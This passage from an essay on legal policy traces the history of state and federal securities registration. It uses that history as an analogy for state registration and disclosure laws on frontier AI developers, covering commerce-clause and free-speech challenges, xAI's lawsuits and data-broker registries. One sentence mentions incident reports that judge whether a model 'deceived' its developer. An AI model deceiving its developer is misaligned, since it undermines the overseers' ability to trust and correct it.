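The complaint is stronger against laws that apply to anyone who uses AI for certain decisions, such as Colorado's. The commentary mentions bias audits, which the frontier-model laws do not require. The complaint would also be stronger if legislators lowered the revenue threshold. For a company with $50 million in revenue, the same $480,000 of paperwork in three states would cost about 1 percent of revenue.

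## Why did Congress keep state registration in 1933 and override it in 1996?

In 1933 Congress added a federal registration system and left the state systems in place, so companies had to satisfy both the SEC and the states. The federal and state systems ran side by side until 1996, when Congress ended state registration for exchange-listed companies, mutual funds and most private offerings. It left the states in charge of many of the securities that small companies sell.

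### What Congress borrowed from the states

The Securities Act of 1933 copied the main idea of the blue-sky laws, registration before sale. Companies had to file a registration statement and wait twenty days before selling new securities to the public across state lines. The FTC ran the system until the SEC took over in 1934. James Landis, who helped draft the act, wrote in 1934 that much of the states' experience had gone into it.

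The Securities Act (U.S. Congress, 1933) lists 32 items that an ordinary company had to disclose in its registration statement. They include some that merit states judged, such as the commission the company was paying on the sale and anything it had paid to promoters in the previous two years. A merit state could refuse an offering because the commission was 30 percent, but the FTC could only make sure that the company had disclosed it.

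In his speech *The Securities Act of 1933*, Baldwin Bane (1933), who ran the FTC's securities division, told state securities commissioners that the act did not stop a company from selling even the most speculative security, as long as buyers could see how speculative it was. The act also made it illegal to tell a buyer that the FTC had approved a security.

Bane also reported that by September 17, 1933, companies had filed 227 statements, of which 115 were in effect and 80 were still under examination. The FTC had stopped five with formal orders, and 27 companies had withdrawn theirs at the staff's suggestion. So 32 of the 147 filings that the staff had dealt with, or 22 percent, had not gone through. The comparable figure for the first two years in Kansas was 56 percent. Companies whose federal filings did not go through could also fix their papers and try again, while a company that Joseph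 Dolley thought unfair had to change its business or its terms.

The 27 withdrawals show that officials had more influence than their five formal orders suggest. Platt (2024) calls the standard history of the 1933 act an "origin myth" and argues that historians should look beyond the statute's text to how officials administered it. This fits Sargent's finding that, fifty years later, state officials were making much of the law in comment letters.

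### Did an early draft include merit review?

President Roosevelt first backed a bill by Huston Thompson, a former FTC chairman. According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, Thompson modelled it on the blue-sky laws. Time's 1933 news report *Caveat Venditor* said the bill largely followed Britain's Companies Act, which relied on disclosure.

Historians usually say that the draft contained a kind of merit review, because it would have let the FTC revoke the registration of an unsound business. But a committee's explanation of the power to revoke, printed in June 1933 in the broadcasters' trade bulletin NAB Reports, mentions false filings, advertisements that didn't match the filings, and fraud, but not unsound businesses. The committee may have been describing a revised bill rather than the draft.

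Thompson also sounds like a supporter of disclosure in his testimony. *Reflections on Dual Regulation of Securities* (Warren, 1984), a defence of state regulation, describes his exchange with a congressman who worried that disclosure alone would come too late to help investors. Thompson answered that the aim was to let buyers recognise worthless stock, and that preventing its sale would take Congress into an area that state laws already covered.

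Congress found his bill too strict in some places and too lenient in others. Sam Rayburn, a Texas congressman, asked for a new one, and Landis and another lawyer, Benjamin Cohen, wrote it. Their version, which did not include merit review, became the act.

Roosevelt had a separate reason for avoiding merit review. Bane told the commissioners that the president wanted no federal action that people could read as approving or guaranteeing a security. If the government approves a share and the company then fails, buyers will blame the government. Governor Newsom had a similar worry about public overconfidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

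### Why the state laws stayed

The House wanted to do more for the states than leave their laws alone. Its bill revived Edward Denison's idea of making it a federal crime to sell securities across state lines in breach of the buyer's state law. A Commerce Department official told the House that this would assure the states that Congress meant to help them. Critics objected that it would turn state laws into federal ones, including laws that legislatures had not yet written. The Senate removed the provision, and the final act omitted it.

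The savings clause survived, leaving each state with the same legal authority as before but no new way to reach a seller in New York. Mail-order promoters now had to register with the federal government, which was an improvement, but an Illinois official who refused an offering still had trouble enforcing the refusal outside Illinois.

Congress had several reasons to keep the state laws. Most state administrators had told it that they needed a federal law to stop interstate sales, and none of them was asking to be replaced. Campbell, who thinks the decision was a mistake, suggests that in the depths of the Depression legislators were unlikely to worry about too much regulation. The federal act also exempted private sales and offerings made entirely within one state, and it let the FTC exempt small issues. Only state officials would see anything about those offerings before they were sold.

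Another reason may have been some doubt in 1933 about whether the Constitution let Congress regulate how companies raised money. The Supreme Court didn't settle the breadth of Congress's power over commerce until 1937. If the Court had struck down the federal act, the states would still have had their own laws.

Bane proposed that the federal government and the states exchange information, with each still making its own decisions. He offered to send each registration statement to the state where the company had its main office, report all filings and stop orders to every state, and sell copies cheaply. In return, he asked the states to report the applications they received and, on request, their decisions.

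### Why the double system lasted

Smith found in 1937 that no state had repealed its law because of the federal act, and that public interest in securities had, if anything, energized state officials. By 1940, Congress had put similar savings clauses in five more securities statutes.

The companies best able to lobby against state registration had the least reason to, because nearly every state already exempted exchange-listed shares. The companies it did affect were mostly small and new, and they raised money too rarely to keep a lobbyist in Washington.

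Small companies also learned to avoid the difficult states, so fewer of them reached the point of demanding a new federal law.

State regulators defended their powers energetically, and the federal regulator rarely challenged them. In 1964 Congress, acting as the local legislature, even wrote a blue-sky law for the District of Columbia, where dishonest dealers had been operating for decades. The law licensed brokers and punished fraud but left out securities registration, the requirement that companies complained about most. It is therefore weaker evidence that Congress believed in local regulation than Warren suggests.

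Opposition to state registration grew in the 1980s. In September 1983 the Securities Industry Association, the trade group of the investment banks, told the SEC that the burden of the double system far outweighed its benefits to investors, and asked for one national system. Before 1933, its predecessor had dropped its support for a federal law, arguing that state laws had made one unnecessary. The group had usually preferred whichever government was less likely to review its offerings. Also in September 1983, an SEC commissioner, John Evans, told state regulators that the best way to avoid preemption was to work harder at uniformity. The threat of preemption helps explain why states joined so many joint schemes, including the SCOR form and coordinated review.

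### What Congress overrode in 1996

A House bill introduced in 1995 would have ended state control over raising money, except for offerings within a single state and cases of fraud. Campbell traces how Congress narrowed it. Dee Harris, then president of NASAA, testified against any loss of the states' power to register and review offerings, and Arthur Levitt, the SEC chairman, declined to endorse preemption. When the bill became the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996, the states kept authority over most small offerings, including those under Regulation A and Rules 504 and 505.

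The surviving preemption applies to covered securities, a class that Congress and the SEC have since expanded. The table lists the main categories and what a state may still require before or during the sale.

| Covered security | Exempt since | What a state may still require |
|---|---|---|
| Shares listed on a major exchange | 1996 | Nothing |
| Mutual funds | 1996 | Notice filing and fee |
| Private offerings under Rule 506 | 1996 | Notice filing and fee |
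| Sales to "qualified purchasers" | 1996, once the SEC defines the term | Notice filing and fee |
| Crowdfunding | 2012 | Notice filing and fee, but only in the company's home state or a state whose residents buy at least half |
| Regulation A, Tier 2 | 2015 | Notice filing and fee |

These categories differed greatly in practical importance. The exemption for listed shares mostly closed the few gaps the states had left. If Apple had gone public in 1997 with a listing on Nasdaq's main market, Massachusetts could not have banned the sale.

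Mutual funds gained more. Investors buy most fund shares from the fund, not on an exchange, so the old exemption did not help funds, and a fund that sells new shares every day needs permission continuously. Rule 506 mattered most to companies raising money. Campbell counted more than 25,000 offerings under it in 25 months between 2008 and 2010, and no state could require any of them to register.

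The category for qualified purchasers was potentially the largest. Congress let the SEC decide who qualified, limited only by the public interest and the protection of investors. In 2001 the SEC proposed including every accredited investor, the mostly wealthy buyers who already dominated private offerings, but it never adopted the proposal. A broad definition could have ended most state registration without another vote in Congress.

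The states kept four things:

- **Antifraud authority.** It still reaches every security, covered or not.
- **Notice filings.** For most covered securities they can ask for copies of what the company sends the SEC.
- **Fees.** A state that can no longer review a mutual fund's offering can still charge the fund for filing.
- **Registration of everything else.** This includes companies that register with the SEC but don't list on a major exchange, and many small offerings.

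Preemption was easier for the states to accept because they kept much of the fee income from offerings they no longer had to review. The act also let them continue to license brokers and supervise smaller investment advisers.

Congress narrowed the first item a little in 1998, when it barred most large class actions under state fraud law over shares listed on a national exchange. State officials can still bring their own cases.

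### The JOBS Act and Lindeen v. SEC

The division of authority that Congress set in 1996 stayed roughly the same for sixteen years, although both sides tried to change it. In 2009, after the financial crisis, a Senate draft of the Dodd-Frank Act would have given the states back their authority over Rule 506 offerings, but the provision was not in the final law.

By contrast, the JOBS Act of 2012 freed crowdfunding, in which a company sells small amounts of securities to many people through a website, from state registration. Congress limited each company to $1 million a year at first and restricted how much each investor could buy. As the table shows, it also let the company's home state keep its notice filing and fee. Legislators who want to simplify AI filings could borrow that arrangement, because it makes clear which state collects the paperwork and still lets the other states punish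 fraud.

The act also raised the ceiling on Regulation A offerings and let the SEC decide whether states could still review them. The SEC split these offerings into two tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers up to $20 million. The states can still require registration.
- **Tier 2** covered up to $50 million at first and now covers up to $75 million. The company has to provide audited accounts and keep reporting after the sale. Ordinary investors face a limit on how much they can buy unless the shares are going onto an exchange. States can ask only for notice filings and fees.

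The tiers overlap, so a company raising $10 million can choose either.

State regulators repeatedly wrote to the SEC to oppose this and persuaded members of Congress to write too. They won a concession on Tier 1. The first version of the rule would have stopped states from regulating offers, though not sales, in Tier 1 as well. The final version, from March 2015, left Tier 1 entirely to the states.

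Montana and Massachusetts then sued over Tier 2. The JOBS Act had tied the exemption to sales to a "qualified purchaser" and left the SEC to define the term. The SEC defined it as anyone offered or sold securities in a Tier 2 offering. The states argued that the SEC had exceeded its authority, since a definition that includes everybody makes the word "qualified" meaningless. Ordinary English usage supported them, but the statute told the SEC to define the term and allowed it to use different definitions for different kinds of securities. In June 2016, in *Lindeen v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the rule.

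The *Lindeen* court applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a state bringing the same case today would have a somewhat better chance in principle. It would probably still lose, because judges can still respect a statute that expressly leaves a word's definition to an agency.

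### Missouri's rules on investment advice

States and the securities industry have also disputed where fraud ends and ordinary regulation begins under the states' remaining powers. In 2023 Missouri began requiring brokers and advisers to get a client's signature before considering a social or other non-financial aim in their advice. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, successor to the group that had asked for a national system in 1983, sued. It argued that the 1996 act preempted the rules because the act also limits which records states can require brokers to keep.

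NASAA supported Missouri, arguing that the savings clauses in the 1996 act protect a state's power over fraud, deceit and unlawful conduct, and that these rules fell within that power. *The Future of Blue Sky Laws*, a note the law firm Harris Beach wrote before the case was decided, warned that a win for Missouri could encourage more states to write their own rules. In August 2024 a federal district court ruled for the industry group and permanently blocked the rules.

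The case shows the weak point of an antifraud savings clause, which leaves courts to decide which preventive rules count as antifraud rules. Preemption would mean very little if a state could call any signature or recordkeeping requirement a fraud rule, but a state that could write no preventive rules would have to wait for someone to lie. Courts would face the same question under a law that preserved only states' "antifraud" powers over AI developers.

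The dispute over state registration has continued. NASAA's 2025 paper *Preserve State Registration of Micro-Offerings and Finders* defends state review of the smallest offerings, while the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has published an argument for replacing all state registration with a single set of federal rules.

### What companies chose

Congress and the SEC unintentionally created a useful way to study state registration of small offerings, because the same company could often choose between a route that required it and a federal route that did not.

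| Offerings | Route open to state registration | Route closed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation D, up to $1 million, 2008–2010 | About 21% | Rule 506: about 79% |
| Regulation D, $1 million to $5 million, 2008–2010 | About 8% | Rule 506: about 92% |
| All Regulation D, a later 18 months | Rules 504 and 505: 1,274 | Rule 506: 32,166 |
| Regulation A, up to $20 million, June 2015 to May 2016 | Tier 1: 37 | Tier 2: 25 |

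All the figures come from Campbell, who took the third row from a later count by Warren. In that row, Rule 506 accounts for about 94 percent of all Regulation D offerings. That share overstates issuers' preference for Rule 506, because many of those offerings were too large for the other rules. In Campbell's earlier sample, about 55 percent were for $5 million or less, small enough for Rule 504 or Rule 505.

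The second row is the most informative. Rule 505 covered offerings of up to $5 million, and its federal conditions were close to those of Rule 506. It was easier in one way, because Rule 506 requires buyers who aren't accredited to understand the investment or have an adviser who does. A company that chose Rule 506 anyway was probably avoiding state regulation. But many states exempted Rule 505 offerings, so many of these companies were choosing between no state review and conditions that varied by state. Rule 506 also has no ceiling, which may have appealed to a company that was raising $4 million but hoped for $6 million.

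The two tiers of Regulation A suggest a weaker preference for avoiding state review. Of the 62 offerings small enough for either tier, 25 (40 percent) used Tier 2. Those companies accepted the cost of an audit and continuing reports, presumably in large part to avoid state review. The other 37 used Tier 1, which requires it. For a company selling in one or two states, registering there can cost less than an audit.

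These figures cover a single year, and a small one. Campbell expected neither tier to attract many companies. The growth in Regulation A filings by 2022 suggests he was too pessimistic, but the total doesn't show which tier companies preferred.

### Was state review useless or only unwelcome?

Campbell reads the migration to Rule 506 as evidence that state registration did harm without a matching benefit. The numbers are strong evidence of the harm, because they show that companies thought state registration cost more than it was worth to them.

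Companies' choices about state registration are much weaker evidence of whether it helped investors, because investors didn't make those choices. Suppose restaurants could opt out of health inspections. Dirty kitchens would opt out, but so would many clean ones that didn't want the bother, so the number opting out would not show whether inspections prevent food poisoning.

Campbell's side has a better argument. If buyers had valued a state's approval, they should have been willing to pay more for registered shares, and some honest companies would have registered to get the higher price. Companies pay to list on an exchange partly because investors trust listed shares, but hardly any small company registered with a state to gain that kind of trust.

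This argument is strongest for the accredited investors who bought most of the small Rule 506 offerings, since they can often ask for documents, hire a lawyer or afford a loss. Merit review was meant to protect people like the farmers around Maple Hill, who mostly didn't buy these offerings. So companies' choice of Rule 506 shows that state review had little value to rich investors. It doesn't show whether review had value to ordinary investors, and the old studies of refused offerings didn't settle that either.

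### Did fraud rise after 1996?

State regulators believe that preemption allowed more fraud. NASAA's yearly lists of top frauds are good evidence that people used Rule 506 to steal, but without a fraud rate, they can't show that fraud became more common.

Warren counted about 21,000 Rule 506 offerings a year. If the states had brought, say, 200 fraud cases a year involving them, that would be just under 1 percent. To interpret that figure, we would need the rate for similar offerings that did register. The number of cases also depends on how many investigators the states employ.

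Comparing the years before and after 1996 wouldn't solve this, because the internet made it much cheaper to find victims over the same period, and the stock market boomed and crashed twice by 2009. Many schemes also come to light years after they began, because they tend to collapse in a crash, when investors ask for their money back.

Fraud was fairly common under full state registration. Warren describes a Salt Lake City company called Universal Clearing House, whose salesmen came to the town of Johnson, Kansas, a few years before 1984 and promised a return of 8.4 percent a month. More than 25 people invested a total of about $400,000. The company was paying early investors with later investors' money, and it went bankrupt with nothing left for investors. Kansas had passed the first blue-sky law, and no federal statute then limited its power to refuse an offering.

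A fair test would compare Rule 506 offerings with Rule 504 or Rule 505 offerings of the same size, in the same years and industries, and count how many ended in a fraud judgment. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and it would be hard to run now because so few companies chose the rules that left offerings subject to state review.

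## Can a state make an out-of-state developer register, and can the developer avoid it?

The mail-order promoters of the 1920s were safe largely because the buyer's state could not get them into court. Distant sellers have since lost most of that protection, partly through *Travelers Health Association v. Virginia*, a 1950 Supreme Court case about a blue-sky law. The association, based in Nebraska, sold health insurance by mail to about 800 Virginians and had no office in Virginia. Virginia ordered it to stop until it had registered and agreed that Virginians could sue it there. The Court upheld the order by five votes to four. Courts now generally accept that a state can sue a company over business it deliberately does there, even if nobody from the company has ever visited.

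So a developer with paying customers in New York would struggle to argue that New York's courts have no power over it. It has better arguments that the Constitution limits what New York can require.

### Edgar v. MITE

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer that this power also limits the states, even when Congress has not acted. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses. Under the *Pike* test, named after a 1970 case, judges can also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if it burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the state.

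*Edgar v. MITE* (1982) concerned an Illinois law on tender offers, which are public offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders, usually to take the company over. If the target company had certain links to Illinois, the bidder had to register with the Illinois secretary of state and wait 20 days. The secretary could hold a hearing and refuse an offer he found inequitable, which made this a form of merit review. MITE, a company based in Connecticut, made an offer for Chicago Rivet & Machine without complying with the law, and sued to challenge it.

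The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law. About 27 percent of Chicago Rivet's shareholders lived in Illinois, but if the state had refused to register MITE's offer, the other 73 percent couldn't have sold to MITE either. A majority held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting out-of-state shareholders and that the burden on commerce outweighed any local benefit. Four justices also wrote that a state can't directly regulate sales that take place wholly outside it. Justice White's opinion distinguished blue-sky laws, which the Court had upheld in *Hall v. Geiger-Jones* because they covered only sales inside the state.

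### National Pork Producers v. Ross

In 2018 California voters banned the in-state sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and raise hardly any pigs, so farmers elsewhere had to make nearly all the changes. Pork producers sued, arguing that a state law with this much practical effect in other states is almost always invalid.

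In 2023 all nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch observed that in a national economy many state laws affect what people do elsewhere. The producers also lost on the *Pike* test, by five votes to four, but the five disagreed about why, and six justices wanted courts to keep using the test. The Court did not overrule *MITE*, and described the Illinois law in that case as one that had directly regulated transactions outside the state. In 2025 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to stop Minnesota from applying a drug-price law to sales made wholly outside the state.

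Together, the two cases let a state set terms for what enters its own market, even if sellers elsewhere have to change what they do, but not control a sale between a buyer and a seller who are both in other states.

### Users, training runs and head offices

A state could base a registration duty on any of three connections with a developer, and the arguments differ for each.

**Offering a model to residents** is the connection closest to *Ross*. *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier 2025) makes the best argument against state power here. The pork producers in *Ross* could separate the pigs meant for California from the rest, but a developer doesn't do a separate training run for each state. A state that changes how a company trains its model therefore changes the model for everyone nationwide, including people who had no vote on the rule.

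This is a good argument against a state rule on training methods but a very weak one against a filing requirement, because a form sent to New York doesn't alter the model that somebody in Ohio uses. A power to refuse releases would fall in between. It would resemble California's pork law if New York could hold a model back only from New Yorkers, and the Illinois takeover law in *MITE* if New York could stop the developer from releasing the model anywhere.

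States can argue first that Congress hasn't acted. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein argues that federal law can displace state law but its absence can't, and that the Constitution doesn't require regulation to be efficient. The harms the frontier laws describe, such as a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people, would also fall on the state's own residents. That gives the state a much stronger local interest than Illinois had in the price an Oregon shareholder got for her stock.

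**Training in the state** is local conduct, like running a factory, so the state's legal position is quite strong. Frazier would object that a state's training rules shape the product everywhere, but Michigan's workplace rules have always affected cars sold in other states. In practice, though, a company can avoid the rules by training somewhere else.

**Having a head office in the state** gives its courts the broadest power over a company, which can be sued there about almost anything. It doesn't give the state control over the company's sales elsewhere. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to let California require royalties for artists when a Californian resold their work in another state. Requiring a local company to file its name and owners is a much smaller use of state power and should be legally safe.

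New York's disclosure statement rests on the first two connections, so a commerce challenge to the statement alone would probably fail.

### Can a state make a company publish its opinions?

The First Amendment is a bigger threat to laws that require fuller disclosure. The main test is a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), filed on December 29, 2025. It challenges AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, covering the data's general sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic (artificially generated) material.

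In its complaint against AB 2013, quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, destroys its property in trade secrets, and is too vague. The first claim could also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, while the other two probably threaten only AB 2013.

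The outcome will depend heavily on which test the judges use. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three. The two less strict tests can apply only if the speech is commercial, which roughly means that it relates to a sale.

| Test | What the state must show | Where judges have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass. | Reports on risks that online services pose to children |
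| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | AB 2013, in the trial court |
| *Zauderer* | The facts are uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome to give | A city's notice to phone buyers about radiation |

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. He thought the training-data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare the models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny, and MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he found "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" for xAI. He denied the request because the company's evidence was thin. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing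 its "generalizations and hypotheticals".

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued there in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes the brief that this free-speech organisation filed a week later, arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems. The court was expected to rule before the end of 2026, and the appeal still appears to be pending in early December.

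### The climate ruling

On November 9 the same appeals court decided a case that may matter more for frontier-model laws. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, calls it a partial victory for the US Chamber of Commerce and the other business groups that had sued. The ruling is preliminary, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the judges divided the disclosures:

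- **A company's own emissions**, including those from the energy it buys. California can require these reports for now. They passed the middle test because they give investors accurate facts about the company.
- **Emissions by suppliers and customers.** These failed strict scrutiny. The information belongs to other people, so companies would often have had to estimate it.
- **Reports on climate-related financial risk.** These also failed. They required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputations, and judgments about strategy on a politically contested subject.

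The filings that AI developers must make fall on both sides of this line. New York's disclosure statement lists names, addresses and owners, which are plainly factual. An incident report is also mostly factual, although deciding that a model "deceived" its developer takes some judgment. A framework describes the company's own policies. In 2024 a Ninth Circuit panel suggested that a state could require social media companies to disclose their existing policies, but it blocked a California law that made them report on topics such as hate speech and misinformation.

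Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the most vulnerable to legal challenge because they are predictions about a risk that the state defines. A company could describe them in almost the same words the court used about climate reports. California would answer that the summaries concern the company's own product, not the politics of climate change, and that a buyer might reasonably want to know what testing found. California's argument seems better to me, but it is far from certain to win, particularly if AI risk becomes a partisan subject.

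A court may block a requirement to file a summary even if the summary isn't made public. The Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement to report on risks to children, even though companies gave those reports to the state on request and didn't have to publish them.

A ruling against SB 53 would bind federal courts in nine western states, but not those in New York and Illinois, which fall under other appeals courts. The climate case also shows a risk for drafters, because the trial judge must now decide whether California's emissions law can survive without the part on suppliers and customers. If it can't, the state will probably lose the reports on companies' own emissions too.

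### What the Justice Department has filed

In January 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force that President Trump's December 2025 executive order had called for. According to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*, its only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation. Since then the Justice Department appears to have entered two cases, both started by xAI, and neither concerns a frontier-model law.

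The first was over a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported the department's move on April 24. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department argued, in part, that the law exempted systems used to increase diversity and so allowed people to be treated differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires. This argument concerns equal treatment, not interstate commerce.

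No judge decided xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that the state had repealed the law by mid-July. The federal intervention may have sped up the repeal, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once in 2025, before the federal task force existed.

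The second case is in Minnesota, which banned software that uses AI to make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in August. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) says such a statement lets the government give its views on a case. Filing one doesn't make the government a party.

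On September 4 the judge refused to block the ban. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. xAI appealed the same day.

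So the task force has no court victory yet, and no court has considered the argument from *MITE* and *Ross* against a frontier-model law. But the rulings on xAI's requests show that a company has to present evidence early. A frontier developer that wants New York's law blocked before January 1 has little time left.

### Leaving a state, or leaving the threshold

Issuers that disliked a state's securities officials often chose not to sell there, as Apple did in 1980. A developer that serves its model from its own computers could do the same by refusing accounts with New York billing addresses and blocking New York internet connections. Some residents would get around the block, but a developer that seriously tried to keep them out would have a fair defence.

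Companies do leave states over regulation. The social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025 over the state's age-verification law. But Bluesky was small, and the law would have changed how it treated every user in the state. For a large AI developer, leaving would cost far more than staying. California, New York and Illinois have about 72 million people, or 21 percent of the country. If a developer earns $1 billion a year from American customers, spread evenly by population, leaving the three states would cost it $210 million, more than 140 times the cost of staying. Staying would cost about $480,000 in paperwork, on the earlier rough estimate, plus perhaps $1 million in fees, assuming New York and Illinois each charged $500,000.

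That comparison would change if a state could refuse or delay a model, because the developer might then release it everywhere else first, putting pressure on the state's officials to hurry.

Moving the training run helps even less. Developers already train many of their largest models in states with cheap power and land, such as Texas and Tennessee. Moving a data centre out of New York, or a head office to Texas, puts a company beyond New York's reach only if it also has no users there. That describes a start-up that has not yet sold anything or a company that keeps its models to itself, and either would also have to do its own work outside New York.

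Staying under the thresholds is hard for companies already over them. The revenue test counts affiliates, so a company can't get under it by splitting into subsidiaries. A developer could keep a model just under 10^26 operations, but the model would be somewhat less capable, and the cost avoided would be tiny next to the training budget. The revenue threshold matters more for companies that are still growing. The definition of a frontier model also leaves two gaps. A company can train a very capable model below the computing threshold, because better methods get more out of each operation. A model built only for biology may not count as general-purpose, however much computing went into it.

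These routes are closer to the exemptions that small issuers used than to evasion by mail, because the company is staying within limits the legislature set. Anyone can read the price of a share offering, but officials largely have to take a developer's word for how much computing it used.

### Open weights and foreign developers

Publishing a model's weights doesn't release the developer from its duties, because offering a download still counts as deploying the model. But the state loses control over the copies. Someone who downloads a frontier model, removes its safeguards and puts it back online has usually done far too little training to count as a frontier developer. The transparency report on the original developer's website would still describe the original model, not the modified version people are using.

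Developing a model abroad doesn't help a company avoid registration either if it sells in the United States. It would have American customers, a payment processor and probably an American office, and a state could collect a fine from its property in the country.

A developer that combines the two routes is harder to reach, and is the nearest modern equivalent of the old sales by mail. Suppose a laboratory in China trains a model above the threshold and posts the weights on a public website. A company in Illinois downloads them and runs the model on its own computers. The laboratory has no office, bank account or paying customer in Illinois. The Illinois agency can see who made the model, just as Kansas could have read a New York promoter's letterhead. It can write to the laboratory and announce a fine, but foreign courts rarely collect another country's penalties, so the fine would probably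 go unpaid.

The laboratory is harder to reach than the promoter was. The promoter needed the farmer's cheque, and a mail fraud prosecutor could follow the money. A laboratory that publishes model weights to win users or prestige may take no money from Illinois. It may also fall below the revenue threshold, in which case Illinois couldn't fine it for failing to file a statement.

A state could put the duty on companies within its reach, for example by forbidding large cloud providers to host a frontier model whose developer hasn't registered. None of the three laws does this. Such a rule would keep many businesses from using the model through the cloud, but it wouldn't stop someone from running a copy on a private machine. It would also raise much harder questions under *Ross* and the First Amendment than a registration form does.

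For now this gap lets few models through, if only because the laws cover so few developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have head offices in California and sell in every state, and their behaviour so far suggests that they will file. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a group that supports the law, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply with AB 2013 while xAI fought it. Even xAI sued California and Minnesota over their laws, an expense it would have had little reason to take on if it could easily leave those states.

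### Data brokers

Four states already register data brokers, which buy and sell information about people who aren't their customers and can easily operate from anywhere. Vermont began in 2019, California in 2020, and Texas and Oregon in 2024. All four require a broker to register if it deals in their residents' data, wherever its office is, so one broker will often have to register in all four.

In June 2025 two privacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, published a comparison of the four lists as they stood that April. They looked for companies that had registered in at least one state but were missing from another state's list.

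| State | Companies missing | Fine for not registering |
|---|---|---|
| California | 291 | $200 a day |
| Vermont | 309 | $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year |
| Oregon | 475 | Up to $500 a day, up to $10,000 a year |
| Texas | 524 | $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year |

A company counted as unregistered in a state may not have broken that state's law. Texas, for instance, covers a company only if it gets more than half its revenue from other people's data or handles the data of more than 50,000 people. Some companies may hold no data on Vermonters, or may have registered under another name. The groups acknowledged that there could be explanations like these and asked officials in the four states to investigate.

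The comparison also leaves out brokers that registered nowhere, which are the ones most like Don Moun Day. So the number of brokers that should have registered and didn't could be lower or higher than the table suggests.

California had the fewest companies missing from its registry and the only fine without a yearly cap. At $200 a day, a full year without registering costs a broker $73,000 there, compared with $10,000 elsewhere. Larger penalties may therefore improve compliance, but Vermont did almost as well with the smallest daily fine. California and Vermont also have the two oldest registries, so brokers may have had longer to learn about their laws.

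California has enforced its law the most visibly. Its privacy agency announced a sweep of unregistered brokers in October 2024 and has fined a series of companies since, many of them based in other states:

- Accurate Append, from Washington State, paid $55,400.
- S&P Global, the New York financial-data company, paid $62,600. That is $200 a day for 313 days.
- Datamasters, a Texas company that sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, paid $45,000, and the agency ordered it to stop selling Californians' data.

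In 2024, Texas's attorney general wrote to more than 100 companies that seemed to have skipped registration. In January 2025, he included a failure-to-register claim in a larger suit against the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary, Arity. Vermont and Oregon have been much less active.

These cases largely settle whether a state can make an out-of-state company register. California fined companies in Washington, New York and Texas for failing to register, and they paid. The states' difficulty was finding the companies. Hundreds of data brokers do business without the public knowing their names, and registering exposes them to data deletion requests, which gives them a reason to stay off the list.

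A large frontier developer can't hide that way, and it gains little by trying. The fine is also larger, at $1,000 a day in New York. The companies most likely to be missing from the public lists are those abroad and those near the revenue threshold, since outsiders can't be sure which side of it they fall on. New York and Illinois define a large frontier developer in nearly the same words, so their lists should be almost identical once the first statements are in. Anyone will be able to compare them, and a company that appears on only one will struggle to explain the discrepancy by a difference in definitions.

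## How could state registries become a national one?

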